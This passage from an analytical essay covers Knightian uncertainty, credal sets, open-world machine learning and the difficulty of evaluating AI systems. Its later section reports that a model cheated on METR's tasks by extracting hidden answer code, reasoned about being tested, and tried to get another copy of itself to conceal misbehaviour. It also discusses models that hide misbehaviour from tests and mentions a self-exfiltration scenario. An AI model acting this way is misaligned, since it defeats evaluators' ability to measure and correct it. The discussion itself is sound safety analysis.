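The detour avoided every crash but earned 6.4 fewer points per drive, almost a third less than the short route's average. That loss seems reasonable while the danger is unknown, but the program kept taking the detour after 50 observations, when it had a fair idea of the odds. By then it was mostly avoiding what Knight would call risk. On a larger map, the detour reduced the average reward by only about 3 per cent. The detour looked safe only because the record contained at least a thousand observations of each of its cells. If every road had been equally unfamiliar,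 the worst-case rule would not have given it this advantage.

### Learned caution and infra-Bayesianism

In the driving task, the researchers built caution into the decision rule. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) instead wanted programs to learn it from experience. They cite Knight and Ellsberg, and tested their programs on urns of coloured marbles. Green marbles were worth one point, red ones minus one, and white ones zero.

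They first trained an ensemble of 20 networks on these three colours, then trained another network to make the choices. Its only inputs were the average and spread of the ensemble's estimates, and its training also included blue marbles, which the ensemble had not been trained on. It could therefore learn what tends to happen when the ensemble's estimates disagree. In the test, it chose between an urn of white marbles and a mixed urn containing yellow ones, a colour that was new to every network.

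As the number of yellow marbles rose, the program chose the mixed urn less often if blue marbles had lost points in training, and more often if they had earned points. A similar program that moved around a room avoided or collected unfamiliar grey marbles in the same way, though the cautious version also missed some of the green ones. Both programs responded to unfamiliarity, but their designers determined whether they would be cautious or bold by setting the reward for blue. This works as long as later surprises resemble the earlier ones, but a town whose only unfamiliar storms had been harmless would learn to ignore all unfamiliar storms, including dangerous ones.

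Infra-Bayesianism is a more theoretical attempt to handle the same problem. An ordinary Bayesian program assigns probabilities to a list of precise models, and if the true model isn't on the list, it can end up assigning a high probability to a wrong one. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a set of distributions. For example, it might put the chance of a flood at 4 per cent in western storms and leave it completely open in eastern ones. Such a hypothesis can be true even if nobody has written down the right model of eastern storms. The program uses ordinary probabilities where there are grounds for them and otherwise prepares for the worst case.

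*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) presents what it describes as the first working program of this kind. The program had lower worst-case regret than conventional programs, where regret is the gap between the result of the chosen action and that of the best one. This measure favours the program, which is designed to prepare for the worst case. The program handles only problems with a finite number of outcomes and no changing state, so it could not yet plan the drive.

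### Who chooses the set?

All these methods avoid committing to a single probability, which brings them closer to Knight's idea of uncertainty. But someone still has to choose how large the set is, and that choice can determine the decision. Suppose the town had 20 harmless eastern storms on record. At α = 0.15, the highest plausible chance of a flood is 9 per cent, below the mayor's threshold of 10 per cent, so she stays. At α = 0.05, it is 14 per cent, so she evacuates under the maximin rule.

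Löhr and colleagues can answer that α isn't arbitrary, because a result in statistics lets them treat the set as a confidence region. For one unknown probability, α = 0.15 corresponds to about 95 per cent confidence and α = 0.05 to about 99, and scientists routinely choose between such levels. However, the result is an approximation for large samples, and the town doesn't have a large sample. In the emergency-department simulation, the researchers set α at 0.95, which for one unknown probability would mean only about 25 per cent confidence. They built those sets differently, so 0.95 isn't directly comparable with the lower values, but it is hard to see how a user would know which value to pick.

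Another answer is to test the sets against the true distribution. Hofman and colleagues measure coverage, which is how often the set contains the true distribution, and efficiency, which is 1 minus the average width of its intervals. An interval from 0.1 to 0.9 has an efficiency of 0.2. An interval from 0 to 1 always covers the truth but has an efficiency of 0, so users have to trade coverage against efficiency. *probly* (2026) applies similar tests to a range of methods. To know the true distribution, researchers use images that many people have labelled and treat the share of people who chose each label as its probability, but the town's flood record has no comparable data.

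Engineers can also adjust the size of the set to give it a guarantee. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) proves that its sets contain the true distribution with a probability chosen in advance, provided that the new case and the earlier ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If the climate has changed, the eastern storm fails this condition. Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is an average over all storms. If 1 storm in 100 comes from the east, a 95 per cent guarantee could hold even if the set were wrong for every eastern storm. Knight would probably say that a guaranteed success rate is a measurable probability, so the method has turned part of the uncertainty back into risk.

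Grau-Moya and colleagues describe learning as the process that reduces ambiguity to risk, and argue that before it has happened, "acting with confidence on an entirely made-up prior does not seem sensible". This fits Knight's view that the two differ by degree, measured here by the width of the probability interval. It helps less with Knight's example of a manufacturer making a decision about his factory, because there may never be enough precedents to narrow the interval.

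Some of the gain also disappears when a program has to act. Both *Epistemic Deep Learning* and *Foundations of Reliable Inference* convert the set into one distribution by a rule called the intersection probability, which places every outcome's probability the same fraction of the way from its lower to its upper limit, choosing the fraction that makes the total 1. For the town, the probabilities of "flood" and "no flood" both range from 0.1 to 0.9, so the rule sets each to 0.5, the average that the engineers had avoided. A mayor who wants the benefit of the set has to use a decision rule that works on the whole interval, such as maximin.

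The sets also cover only outcomes listed in advance. Given the splattered bug as input, a random-set network could assign belief to the set of all ten digits, but it has no class for a bug.

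## The open-world critique: events that no model lists

The designers of a zip-code reader can add a class for bugs only after somebody has thought of bugs. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) argues that machine learning in general has this weakness. Its methods prepare programs for situations that designers anticipate, but unanticipated situations keep arising.

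Lehman and colleagues want programs to have what they call robustness to Knightian uncertainty, the capacity "to succeed or at least fail gracefully" in unforeseeable situations. One of their examples is the zebra mussel, which crossed from Europe to the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s. The lakes were unlike anything its ancestors had lived in, yet it outcompeted native species and clogged water pipes. They doubt that a self-driving program trained only on American roads would handle British roads as well as human drivers do.

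### A different meaning of "Knightian"

Lehman and colleagues use "Knightian uncertainty" to mean roughly unknown unknowns. Ellsberg's urn contains none, because everyone knows that the ball will be red, black or yellow. The urn might have to contain a green ball to be uncertain in their sense, and none of Ellsberg's bets has a payoff for green.

They use a version of Rumsfeld's grid in which known unknowns are risk and unknown unknowns are Knightian uncertainty. The urn fits neither cell. The number of black balls is a known unknown, but they count an unknown as risk only if people know or can estimate its parameters, which nobody can do before the first draw. The hydrologists' dispute and much of what decision analysts call deep uncertainty have no clear place in the grid either.

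Knight only partly supports the reading that his uncertainty is about events no model lists. The passage Lehman and colleagues quote separates measurable from unmeasurable uncertainty and doesn't mention unlisted events. In Knight's example, a manufacturer considering a bigger factory can list the possible outcomes, a profit or a loss. Townsend et al. would probably be more sympathetic to this reading, because they think Knight's true uncertainty concerns what is possible.

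*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) interprets Knightian uncertainty in the older sense, as covering events that people can list but cannot assign probabilities to. It borrows the term "radical uncertainty" from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King for events that nobody can even conceive of.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* demonstrates Knightian uncertainty with two gambling machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism picks new probabilities before every play. A program that prepares for the worst case chooses the second machine, and keeps choosing it however well the first has paid. The model lists every possible outcome, since a machine either pays or doesn't. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) uses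 "Knightian" differently, reserving it for uncertainty about the precision of one's own prior and classing Ellsberg's problem as ambiguity.

A person can also be aware of a question but not of all its possible answers. In *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*, Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) describe a gambler who has only ever heard of European roulette. He knows he doesn't know where the ball will land, but if the wheel is American, it has a pocket marked 00 that he has never imagined. Similarly, before the geologist arrives, the mayor knows she can't predict what the rain will do but hasn't thought of a landslide. Faulkner and colleagues complain that economists writing about uncertainty deal mostly with possibilities people have already imagined.

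Because of this difference in meaning, Lehman and colleagues' argument is not a reason to reject credal sets for problems like the urn. Credal sets handle missing probabilities, and widening one doesn't add an unlisted event, such as a landslide, to the model. Good results with credal sets therefore don't refute the argument.

### Where the closed world comes from

Lehman and colleagues focus on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Engineers usually describe the problem as a Markov decision process with fixed states and probabilities. The program learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state. Engineers typically assume that the program will use this policy in the same environment it learned in, which makes the world closed.

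The standard goal brings in a further assumption. The program maximises the average value of

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where the Rs are rewards at successive steps and γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, a disaster 100 steps later counts for about 37 per cent of its full weight, and one 1,000 steps later for about 0.004 per cent. The program has almost no reason to avoid the later one.

Training also happens in episodes, and the environment resets after each one. A robot may learn to finish a task slightly faster by straining its motors, because the next episode starts with fresh ones. During deployment, the wear accumulates. Engineers also train a single program but may deploy thousands of copies, so one kind of rare weather could stop a whole fleet of cars on the same day.

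Researchers have relaxed many of these assumptions. For example, a bounded-parameter Markov decision process gives each probability a range instead of a single value. Lehman and colleagues object that someone still has to specify the ranges in advance. If a new kind of vehicle appears on the roads, widening the range of an existing probability doesn't describe it.

Meta-learning, or learning how to learn, looks more promising. Engineers train a program on many tasks and then test it on new tasks from the same distribution. Suppose the town trained a program on 10,000 simulated rivers with different slopes and soils. Given a new river, an ideal program would measure how the water responded to the first rain, infer which kind of river it was, and apply what it had learned about that kind.

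By the end of such training, a new task need not contain anything unlike what the program has already encountered. Lehman and colleagues conclude that the training therefore does not reward learning to handle real surprises. If no simulated river has a hillside that can collapse, the program can train on 10,000 rivers without encountering a landslide. The world is still closed, because the engineers now list tasks where they used to list states.

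This argument concerns the best possible program under the formal goal, and Lehman and colleagues call their own description of it a caricature. A real program can't store a perfect solution for every river. It might learn general habits, such as checking the gauge again when a forecast fails, and some of these could help in a landslide. The training neither rules out such habits nor guarantees them.

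### Training away the spare fuel

Lehman and colleagues also argue that training for foreseen cases can make a program worse at handling unforeseen ones. They mention an aeroplane that carries only enough fuel to reach its destination. Suppose a program decides how much fuel to load, and every flight in its simulator lands on schedule. Spare fuel adds weight without improving the program's score, so the longer engineers train the program, the closer it gets to loading no spare fuel. A half-trained program that still loaded haphazard amounts would do worse in the simulator but might do better when an airport closes.

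Their real-world example is the mortgage crisis of 2007, which they attribute partly to a model that assumed defaults on risky loans could not become highly correlated. Suppose ten borrowers each have a 5 per cent chance of defaulting. If the defaults are independent, the chance that all ten default is about one in ten trillion. If a fall in house prices would make all ten default, and otherwise none would, the chance is 5 per cent. Lenders who trust the first figure will lend far more than those who trust the second, so the false assumption does more damage the harder they optimise.

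The mortgage crisis shows that this can happen to people who rely on a model. For trained programs, Lehman and colleagues offer a diagram but no experiment. The effect also seems to depend on which cases the engineers foresee. If the simulator includes headwinds, the program will learn to load spare fuel, which will also help when an airport closes.

### An unfamiliar mushroom

A program that gathers mushrooms might learn to tell edible kinds from deadly ones by the size and thickness of the cap, then come across a kind that was not in its training data but has measurements like those of edible mushrooms. A neural network would probably classify it as edible. Lehman and colleagues think the program should probably leave it alone, because the mushroom is new and a mistake could be fatal.

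Lehman and colleagues argue that better measures of epistemic uncertainty, which a deep-learning researcher might propose so that the program notices when a mushroom is new, may miss small differences that matter a great deal. They add that noticing a new mushroom doesn't determine what to do about it. Leaving it makes sense if there is other food, but a starving forager might do better to taste a little. Similarly, a driver who meets a strange object should usually brake, but braking hard on a busy motorway for what turns out to be a plastic bag could cause a crash.

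Researchers in open-world machine learning have gone furthest in building systems that expect new classes. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Open-world Machine Learning*, review the field and divide the work into three steps. The program begins by rejecting inputs that don't seem to belong to any known class. One simple method accepts an input *x* only if

max over *c* of *p*(*c*|*x*) > δ,

where *p*(*c*|*x*) is the probability the network gives to class *c* and δ is a threshold. With δ at 0.5, a zip-code reader that gave each digit a probability of 0.1 for the splattered bug would reject it. A reader that gave "8" a probability of 0.9 would accept it, and the review warns that networks trained on a fixed list of classes tend to be overconfident in this way.

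After rejecting enough inputs, the program sorts them into groups, perhaps bugs in one and coffee stains in another. It then learns these groups as new classes, ideally without forgetting the digits. This partly solves the problem that Rudner and Toner raised, that developers have no examples of "none of the above". Some researchers train networks to be unsure about a collection of irrelevant images, and find that the networks also detect strange images outside it. According to the review, no collection can cover everything.

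It is less helpful about what to do next. When a self-driving car meets a deer or a hole in the road that isn't among its training classes, the review recommends "a predefined safety action", such as stopping or slowing down, so people choose the response before anyone knows what the object will be. This works if one action is safe in nearly every strange situation. A program that reads lung scans can pass an odd case to a doctor, who has time to investigate. The mayor could make evacuation her default for strange storms, but evacuating would be a mistake if the hillside came down on the road out of town.

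### Games that change their rules

Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024), in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, had already used "Knightian" for unknown unknowns and proposed a way to test programs on them. In one of their examples, the rook starts moving like a bishop in the middle of a chess game. Much of what a trained program has learned about which positions are good is then wrong. If the program treats the change as ordinary epistemic uncertainty, it will need a lot of retraining.

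Under one definition, a game of Knightian uncertainty is one in which the transitions between states, the rewards, the available actions and the observations can all change abruptly at any point. The player doesn't know which game it is playing or which games are possible. In a robust Markov decision process, by contrast, the player knows the states and actions, though the probabilities may be uncertain.

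In the near version of their proposed test, a program trained on standard chess would face variants such as Chess 960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. In the far version, after training on such variants, it would have to play poker or backgammon. It would see perhaps five to ten demonstration games and get no model of the rules, so it could not search ahead for good moves.

Samothrakis and colleagues did not run this test. In their only experiment, they fitted two standard learning programs to a simple pattern with a gap in the training data. The programs' mean squared error was about 0.01 outside the gap but about 0.42 and 0.29 inside it, although a person could arguably have filled in the pattern easily. This shows that standard methods can fail where they have no data, but it is little evidence of how a modern game-playing program would handle a new rule.

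The test also does not meet their own definition. The organisers would choose poker in advance and provide demonstrations of it, so the change would not come without warning. Once the organisers published the list of games, developers could train on all of them.

### Evolution's bets

Lehman and colleagues call the usual approach "anticipate-and-train". Engineers collect as many situations as they can, imagine some more, train one policy on all of them and deploy it. Lehman and colleagues favour "diversify-and-filter", which is how they think evolution works.

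Each species is in effect a bet about how to survive in an unpredictable future. Evolution keeps producing new species, and any species can die out, however long it has survived. Species also create unforeseen conditions for one another. When trees grow taller, for instance, animals that can reach high branches gain a new source of food. Evolution can change any part of an animal, including how it learns, whereas engineers usually fix the learning method in advance. Mice have evolved a general fear of open spaces, which could protect them from a predator that no mouse has met before.

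The town could imitate this by keeping fifty varied flood rules, some based on rainfall, others on soil moisture or on calls from farmers upstream. After each unusual storm, it would drop the rules that had failed and add new ones. This would be slow because unusual storms are rare, and people could die if a rule failed. Lehman and colleagues suggest a faster approach, testing varied policies on outlier cases written by people or language models. But somebody then has to imagine the outliers, and they concede that training directly on such cases would still be anticipate-and-train.

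This remedy rests mostly on analogy. Lehman and colleagues report no experiment of their own, but cite simulated populations that adapted to sudden changes, and programs that generalised better after training on problems a computer kept inventing for them. But they say these programs did not learn to handle qualitatively new challenges, and that nobody has yet built a simulated world in which evolution keeps producing novelty for long. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025), which also compares evolution with machine learning, warns against a simple one-to-one mapping between the two.

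The biological evidence is also selective. People noticed the zebra mussel because it thrived, and a species that died in the ballast tank would never have become an example. Lehman and colleagues themselves mention the trilobites, which flourished for more than 200 million years and then went extinct. Evolution as a whole is robust partly because it can continue after species die out. A town that relies on one flood program needs that program to work, and the survival of better programs elsewhere would not protect it.

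### Would a longer list be enough?

A Bayesian could object that unknown unknowns arise only because the list of possibilities is too short. In theory, a prior can cover every world that a computer program could simulate, giving each program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ. Some of these programs simulate collapsing hillsides, so a landslide would have a positive probability before the geologist mentioned it.

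Nobody can carry out this calculation, even approximately, for a real town. The weights also depend on the programming language. If the landslide program is 20 bits longer in one language than in another, its weight is about a million times smaller in the first. So the objection shows that a prior could cover novelty in principle, but the mayor still has no number to use. Lehman and colleagues complain that, under such theories, people are in effect at fault for failing to anticipate everything, even when the calculation is intractable.

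Kay and King remark that "to identify a probability of inventing the wheel is to invent the wheel". One possible answer is to reserve some probability for an unspecified "something else". *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, an online post, gives the example of someone 200 years ago wondering whether physics will be the fastest-moving science in 2023. That person could hardly have conceived of computer science, but could have reasoned that sciences they couldn't imagine would probably appear, and so raised the probability of "no". A commenter on the post would rather call this "model error" than treat it as a special kind of uncertainty.

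The mayor could do the same. The networks give a 4 per cent chance of a flood, and she evacuates above 10 per cent. Suppose she adds 7 per cent for some other disaster that would be as bad as a flood for people who stayed at home. The total is 11 per cent, so she evacuates without having thought of a landslide. But she has to guess whom the unknown disaster would hurt. If it were more likely to strike the road out of town, the same 7 per cent would be a reason to stay. Like the mushroom detector, a probability for "something else" can alert her to a surprise but can't show her which action is safe.

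Lehman and colleagues suspected that unknown unknowns might be very difficult to capture in mathematics. Four months later, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) presented what they describe as the first mathematical model of unknown unknowns in reinforcement learning, in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*. They don't cite Lehman and colleagues, but their model is close to a reply. When their program reaches a state that isn't on its list, it adds the state and gives it the average value of the states already listed.

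They prove an upper limit on the program's total regret, which is its loss over all of training compared with the best policy. For a given problem, the limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes once there are many of them. Four times as many episodes would then double the limit on the total loss and halve the limit on the average loss per episode, so surprises cause little loss per episode in the long run.

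The proof needs strong assumptions. The number of states must be finite, the same actions must be available in every state, and any action must have some chance of leading from any state to any other, so that no mistake is permanent. Unknown states must also be very unlikely to be better than the average known one. The program can therefore encounter states it did not know about, but the proof covers only the kinds of states that these assumptions allow.

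The mushroom example shows why permanence matters. Suppose the program has a model of nineteen edible kinds and one deadly kind. Eating an edible mushroom is worth 1, leaving any mushroom is worth 0.9, and eating a deadly one is worth 0. In an unknown state, the program takes the action with the highest average value over the modeled states. Eating averages 0.95, so it eats the new mushroom. If the mushroom is deadly, the program loses one episode and starts again having learned something, but a real forager would die.

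Another objection is that very broad training may make all of this unnecessary. Lehman and colleagues concede that large language models do well in many ordinary situations because their training covers so many similar ones, and they call the failures of current models a moving target. For example, they write that the ARC puzzles, whose designer wanted tasks with little support in the training data, had stymied language models "until recently".

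Success on the ARC puzzles doesn't refute the general argument, because developers have known the puzzle format for years and may have trained models on many similar puzzles. But events that surprise one person are often familiar to another. Geologists have described landslides that dam rivers, so a model trained on their writings could warn the mayor much as the visiting geologist did. Broad training should help most with surprises of this sort. It helps less with events that nobody has described, and it is hard to know how many important surprises are of that kind.

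It is also unclear whether anyone could test robustness to the unforeseeable because, as Lehman and colleagues acknowledge, a researcher who writes a test has already foreseen what is in it. One way around this is to test a program on events that the researcher knows about but that are missing from the training data. Sun and colleagues did this by removing the strong cyclones from their training data.

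Engineers could also train a flood program on records up to 2000 and test it on what happened afterwards, including events that nobody in 2000 would have thought to list. Lehman and colleagues similarly suggest that developers train language models on data in order of date and test competing models on each new period in turn. Such tests can expose a fragile program, but they can't show that a program will cope with the next surprise, which may be of a different kind. They also require many surprises, so a town that has one strange storm every few decades would wait a long time to learn whether a program's success was due to luck.

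## Uncertainty about AI systems: their behaviour in new conditions and their future course

In the flood case, the mayor is uncertain about the river and uses the five networks to estimate what it will do. People who test or regulate AI systems are instead uncertain about how a system will behave in conditions nobody has tried, and what later systems will be able to do. They can't settle either question from the confidence a network reports in its answers.

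### Equal scores, different behaviour

Suppose the town has one rain gauge on its western slope and another on its eastern slope, and in every storm on record the two showed the same amount of rain. The river always rose 2 centimetres for each millimetre. An engineer trains a simple program to predict the rise:

rise = *a* × (western gauge) + *b* × (eastern gauge)

Any *a* and *b* that add up to 2 fit the whole record perfectly. Tonight the western gauge shows 10 millimetres and the eastern one 50. The program predicts a rise of 20 centimetres if *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, but 100 centimetres if *a* = 0 and *b* = 2. The engineer can't tell from past storms which version to trust.

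Machine-learning researchers use the term underspecification when the data and the test score leave open which of many different programs the training will produce. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues made the term familiar in 2020 with *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained 50 copies of one image-recognition network, changing only the random settings. The copies did almost equally well on the standard test, but their accuracy varied much more on pixelated versions of the photographs. They found a similar pattern in networks that look for diabetic eye disease, when the photographs came from a type of camera missing from the training data.

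Today's language models are far larger than those networks and trained much more broadly, so the 2020 results don't show how much two such models would differ. But a model can still perform well on one kind of task and behave badly on others. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) cite evidence that models which write insecure code also tend to give malicious advice and act deceptively in situations unrelated to code. An evaluator who checked only whether the code ran would miss this behaviour.

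### What a passed test covers

Suppose a model completes 1,000 test tasks without a serious failure. The calculation for harmless eastern storms, with α = 0.05, gives an upper bound of about 0.3 per cent on its failure rate for tasks drawn in the same way as the test.

Now suppose 2 per cent of what users ask for is unlike anything in the test. The model might fail on all of it, so the limit on its overall failure rate rises to about 2.3 per cent. If nobody knows how much of the model's work will be unfamiliar, the test sets no useful limit.

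A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. The research nonprofit METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and observed that it often reasoned about the evaluation environment. OpenAI also told METR about incidents during its own use of the model, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

METR found this partly reassuring, because the misbehaviour was fairly overt and OpenAI had caught and reported it, which suggests OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

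A clean test record could raise the probability that a model misbehaves in secret. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 per cent of the models a company might produce behave well, 30 per cent misbehave openly and 10 per cent misbehave only when nobody can see. A clean test rules out open misbehaviour, so the probability that the model behaves well rises from 60 per cent to 60/70, or 86 per cent, and the probability of hidden misbehaviour rises from 10 to 14 per cent.

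Suppose the company trains its models until none misbehaves openly, and this corrects half of those that did but leaves the other half with misbehaviour that is hidden. Every model then passes, and 25 per cent have hidden misbehaviour. The evaluator would need to know what the training did, which the test results don't show. METR says a traditional evaluation before release cannot settle this, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

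### One model, three time horizons

METR often summarises a model's ability by its 50 per cent time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

METR could not get a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often and the result depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had run in the same set-up.

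| How METR scores cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three without cheating, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the evaluator leaves those four tasks out, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50 per cent, so the way cheating is scored can move it a long way. Leaving out the cheating attempts also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which helps to explain why the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

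This seems to be partly deep uncertainty as decision analysts use the term, where experts don't know or can't agree on the right model. Each scoring rule assumes something about what GPT-5.6 Sol would have done if it could not cheat. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that it would have failed. Leaving them out assumes that it would have done about as well as on the other tasks of that length. METR doesn't know which assumption is right and assigns them no probabilities. Not knowing is enough under the definition, so people at METR don't also have to disagree.

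The third rule raises a different problem. Someone who wants to use the model for programming will not count a stolen answer as a success, but someone who wants to know whether the model could break out of a restricted computer may think the theft shows the relevant skill. They are asking about different abilities, not disagreeing about how the model works, so the nuclear-emergency researchers would probably call this ambiguity rather than deep uncertainty.

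The problem is also easier to reduce than the hydrologists' dispute. METR thinks the prompts and task wording affect how much a model cheats, so its researchers could fix the bugs, reword the instructions and run the tasks again.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly better than other leading models at software and research tasks, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. METR based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This seems reasonable, but an evaluator who uses the trend to set aside a surprising measurement can't also use that measurement to find out whether the trend has changed. METR also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

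### Regulating before the evidence is in

Evaluators study existing models, but policymakers also have to prepare for models that nobody has built yet. Some writers on AI policy call the policymakers' position deep uncertainty. Kolt and colleagues use the phrase this way without giving their own definition.

Kolt and colleagues compare AI to a financial market or a city, where many parts interact and small changes can have large effects. Developers can predict fairly well how a language model's average error in training will fall as they add data and computing power, but they find it much harder to predict which tasks the model will be able to do. For example, earlier models solved 2 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, and the mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems to remain too hard for AI for at least several years. OpenAI's o3 then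 solved over 25 per cent.

According to Kolt and colleagues, the main difficulty is that by the time people understand what an AI system can do, it may be too late to intervene effectively. Nuclear-emergency researchers use "deep uncertainty" in a similar sense, to mean uncertainty that people cannot resolve before they have to act. With AI, people have longer to act, but nobody can say in advance when that time will run out.

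Kolt and colleagues derive three principles from this. Regulators should be able to act early and on a large scale, as governments do when they close borders before an epidemic spreads. They should keep revising their rules as they learn. They should also accept weaker evidence when harm could spread quickly, for instance by tightening a safety standard after interim test results instead of waiting for final ones.

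The argument for a lower standard of evidence depends on how fast the harm grows. Suppose a widely used trading program may have a dangerous fault. Restricting it now costs 10 units and prevents all the harm. If the regulator waits ten weeks for proof and the fault is real, the harm doubles every week, from 1 unit to 1,024. Restricting the program now is then better if the chance of a fault is above 10/1,024, or about 1 per cent. If the harm instead grew by 1 unit a week, it would reach only 11 units, and the chance would have to be above 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

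Critics of the precautionary principle, which allows regulators to act before anyone has established a risk, say that it gives up the benefits of new technology for too little in return. The calculation provides a reply to them for harms that double. A regulator who is sure of the doubling hardly needs a probability, because almost any estimate will be above 1 per cent. But the result in the example depends on whether the harm doubles or grows steadily, and experts may disagree about that too. If they do, the uncertainty has moved from the probability to the model. Kolt and colleagues suggest looking at how closely an AI system is connected to other systems, and leave the details to future work.

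One weakness of the principle of revising rules is that a rule that is easy to change can change for reasons unrelated to new evidence. Kolt and colleagues list ways in which existing rules can change, and one of their examples is the American executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. They note that these rules don't specify what information should lead to a revision, though they think this flexibility may be better than trying to foresee every contingency. They also criticise the European Union's AI Act for defining systemic risk by effects that are "actual or reasonably foreseeable", which leaves out most of what the open-world critics worry about.

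### Plans that don't need agreement

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) draws more on decision analysis. AI companies publish policies that tie safeguards to the dangerous capabilities of their models. Mengesha argues that these policies concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect how companies, governments and others would coordinate if prevention failed.

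He blames this partly on planning that starts from a forecast. If the parties can't agree on the forecast, they do nothing, and if they do agree, their plan fails when the forecast is wrong. He recommends robust decision making, which tests a plan against many possible futures, and applies the idea to institutions. Actors who will never agree on the probability of a disaster can still tell one another what they would do if they saw signs of one.

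He proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's computers but fails to improve itself further. AI companies, cloud providers, power grid operators and government agencies would each file a plan listing the triggers that would make them act, the steps they would take and the resources they would commit. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts in the plans. Some actors might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act on their own triggers.

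The town could do the same on a small scale. One hydrologist puts the chance of a flood at 1 per cent and the other at 30 per cent, and neither will change their estimate. But both might agree to open the school as a shelter if the river rises 50 centimetres in an hour. The bus company might then point out that all its drivers live on the far side of the bridge, a problem the town can discover without settling the probability.

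Mengesha also gives a reason to think filing plans would change behaviour. In experiments based on climate negotiations, players contribute to a common fund that prevents a catastrophe if it grows large enough. When they don't know how large it must be, contributions collapse, even among players who want to cooperate. He thinks each player holds back because they expect the others to. If players could see one another's plans, that expectation might change. They still wouldn't know how large the fund has to be, however, so the registry would remove only part of the problem.

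Companies have reasons to resist, because a public trigger limits their freedom later and, Mengesha says, vagueness helps them bargain with regulators and competitors. The library is also limited to scenarios that somebody has imagined. Mengesha wants coordination to work even when people are deeply uncertain about how AI systems might fail. For that purpose, the telephone numbers and habits that come from rehearsing may be more useful than the scenarios.

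### Scenarios to 2030

Governments also use scenarios to think about how far AI will progress. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes four scenarios. The paper does not represent the OECD's official views.

| Scenario | What AI systems can do in 2030 |
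|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Many tasks that take a person hours, with unreliable results and a lot of human help |
| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days |
| Progress continues | Many professional computer tasks that take a person a month |
| Progress accelerates | Intellectual work at or above human level, towards broad goals that the systems can revise |

Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to these scenarios and say the evidence is too weak to discount any of them. They interviewed nine experts, who mostly expected something like the second or third scenario but thought a wide range plausible. The experts had little confidence in their predictions and cited unknown unknowns as one reason.

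The uncertainty that Hobbs and colleagues describe seems closer to Level 4 on Walker and colleagues' scale, where there are many plausible futures, than to Level 3, where there are a few without probabilities and the uncertainty isn't deep. Hobbs and colleagues don't claim that their four scenarios cover everything. They add eight variants, including capable AI that works only on computers and AI with a poor memory, and point out that progress could be fast until 2027 and then stop. The list may be short mainly because a minister will read only a few scenarios, rather than because the experts could imagine only a few.

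Scenarios without probabilities can also go out of date unnoticed, because no number has to change. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, and in their first scenario progress halts at about the level models had reached by then. Models have improved a good deal since, so a halt at that level no longer looks plausible, although a halt at a higher level might still be.

*AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), similarly gives officials scenarios to test their policies against. It says these scenarios are "not predictions".

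### Forecasts with numbers

Other groups do give probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey on artificial general intelligence (AGI). To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

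The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, gave a median of 2047. Because the experts' 2050 median applies only if the panel reaches that agreement, their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. This figure is approximate because it comes from multiplying medians.

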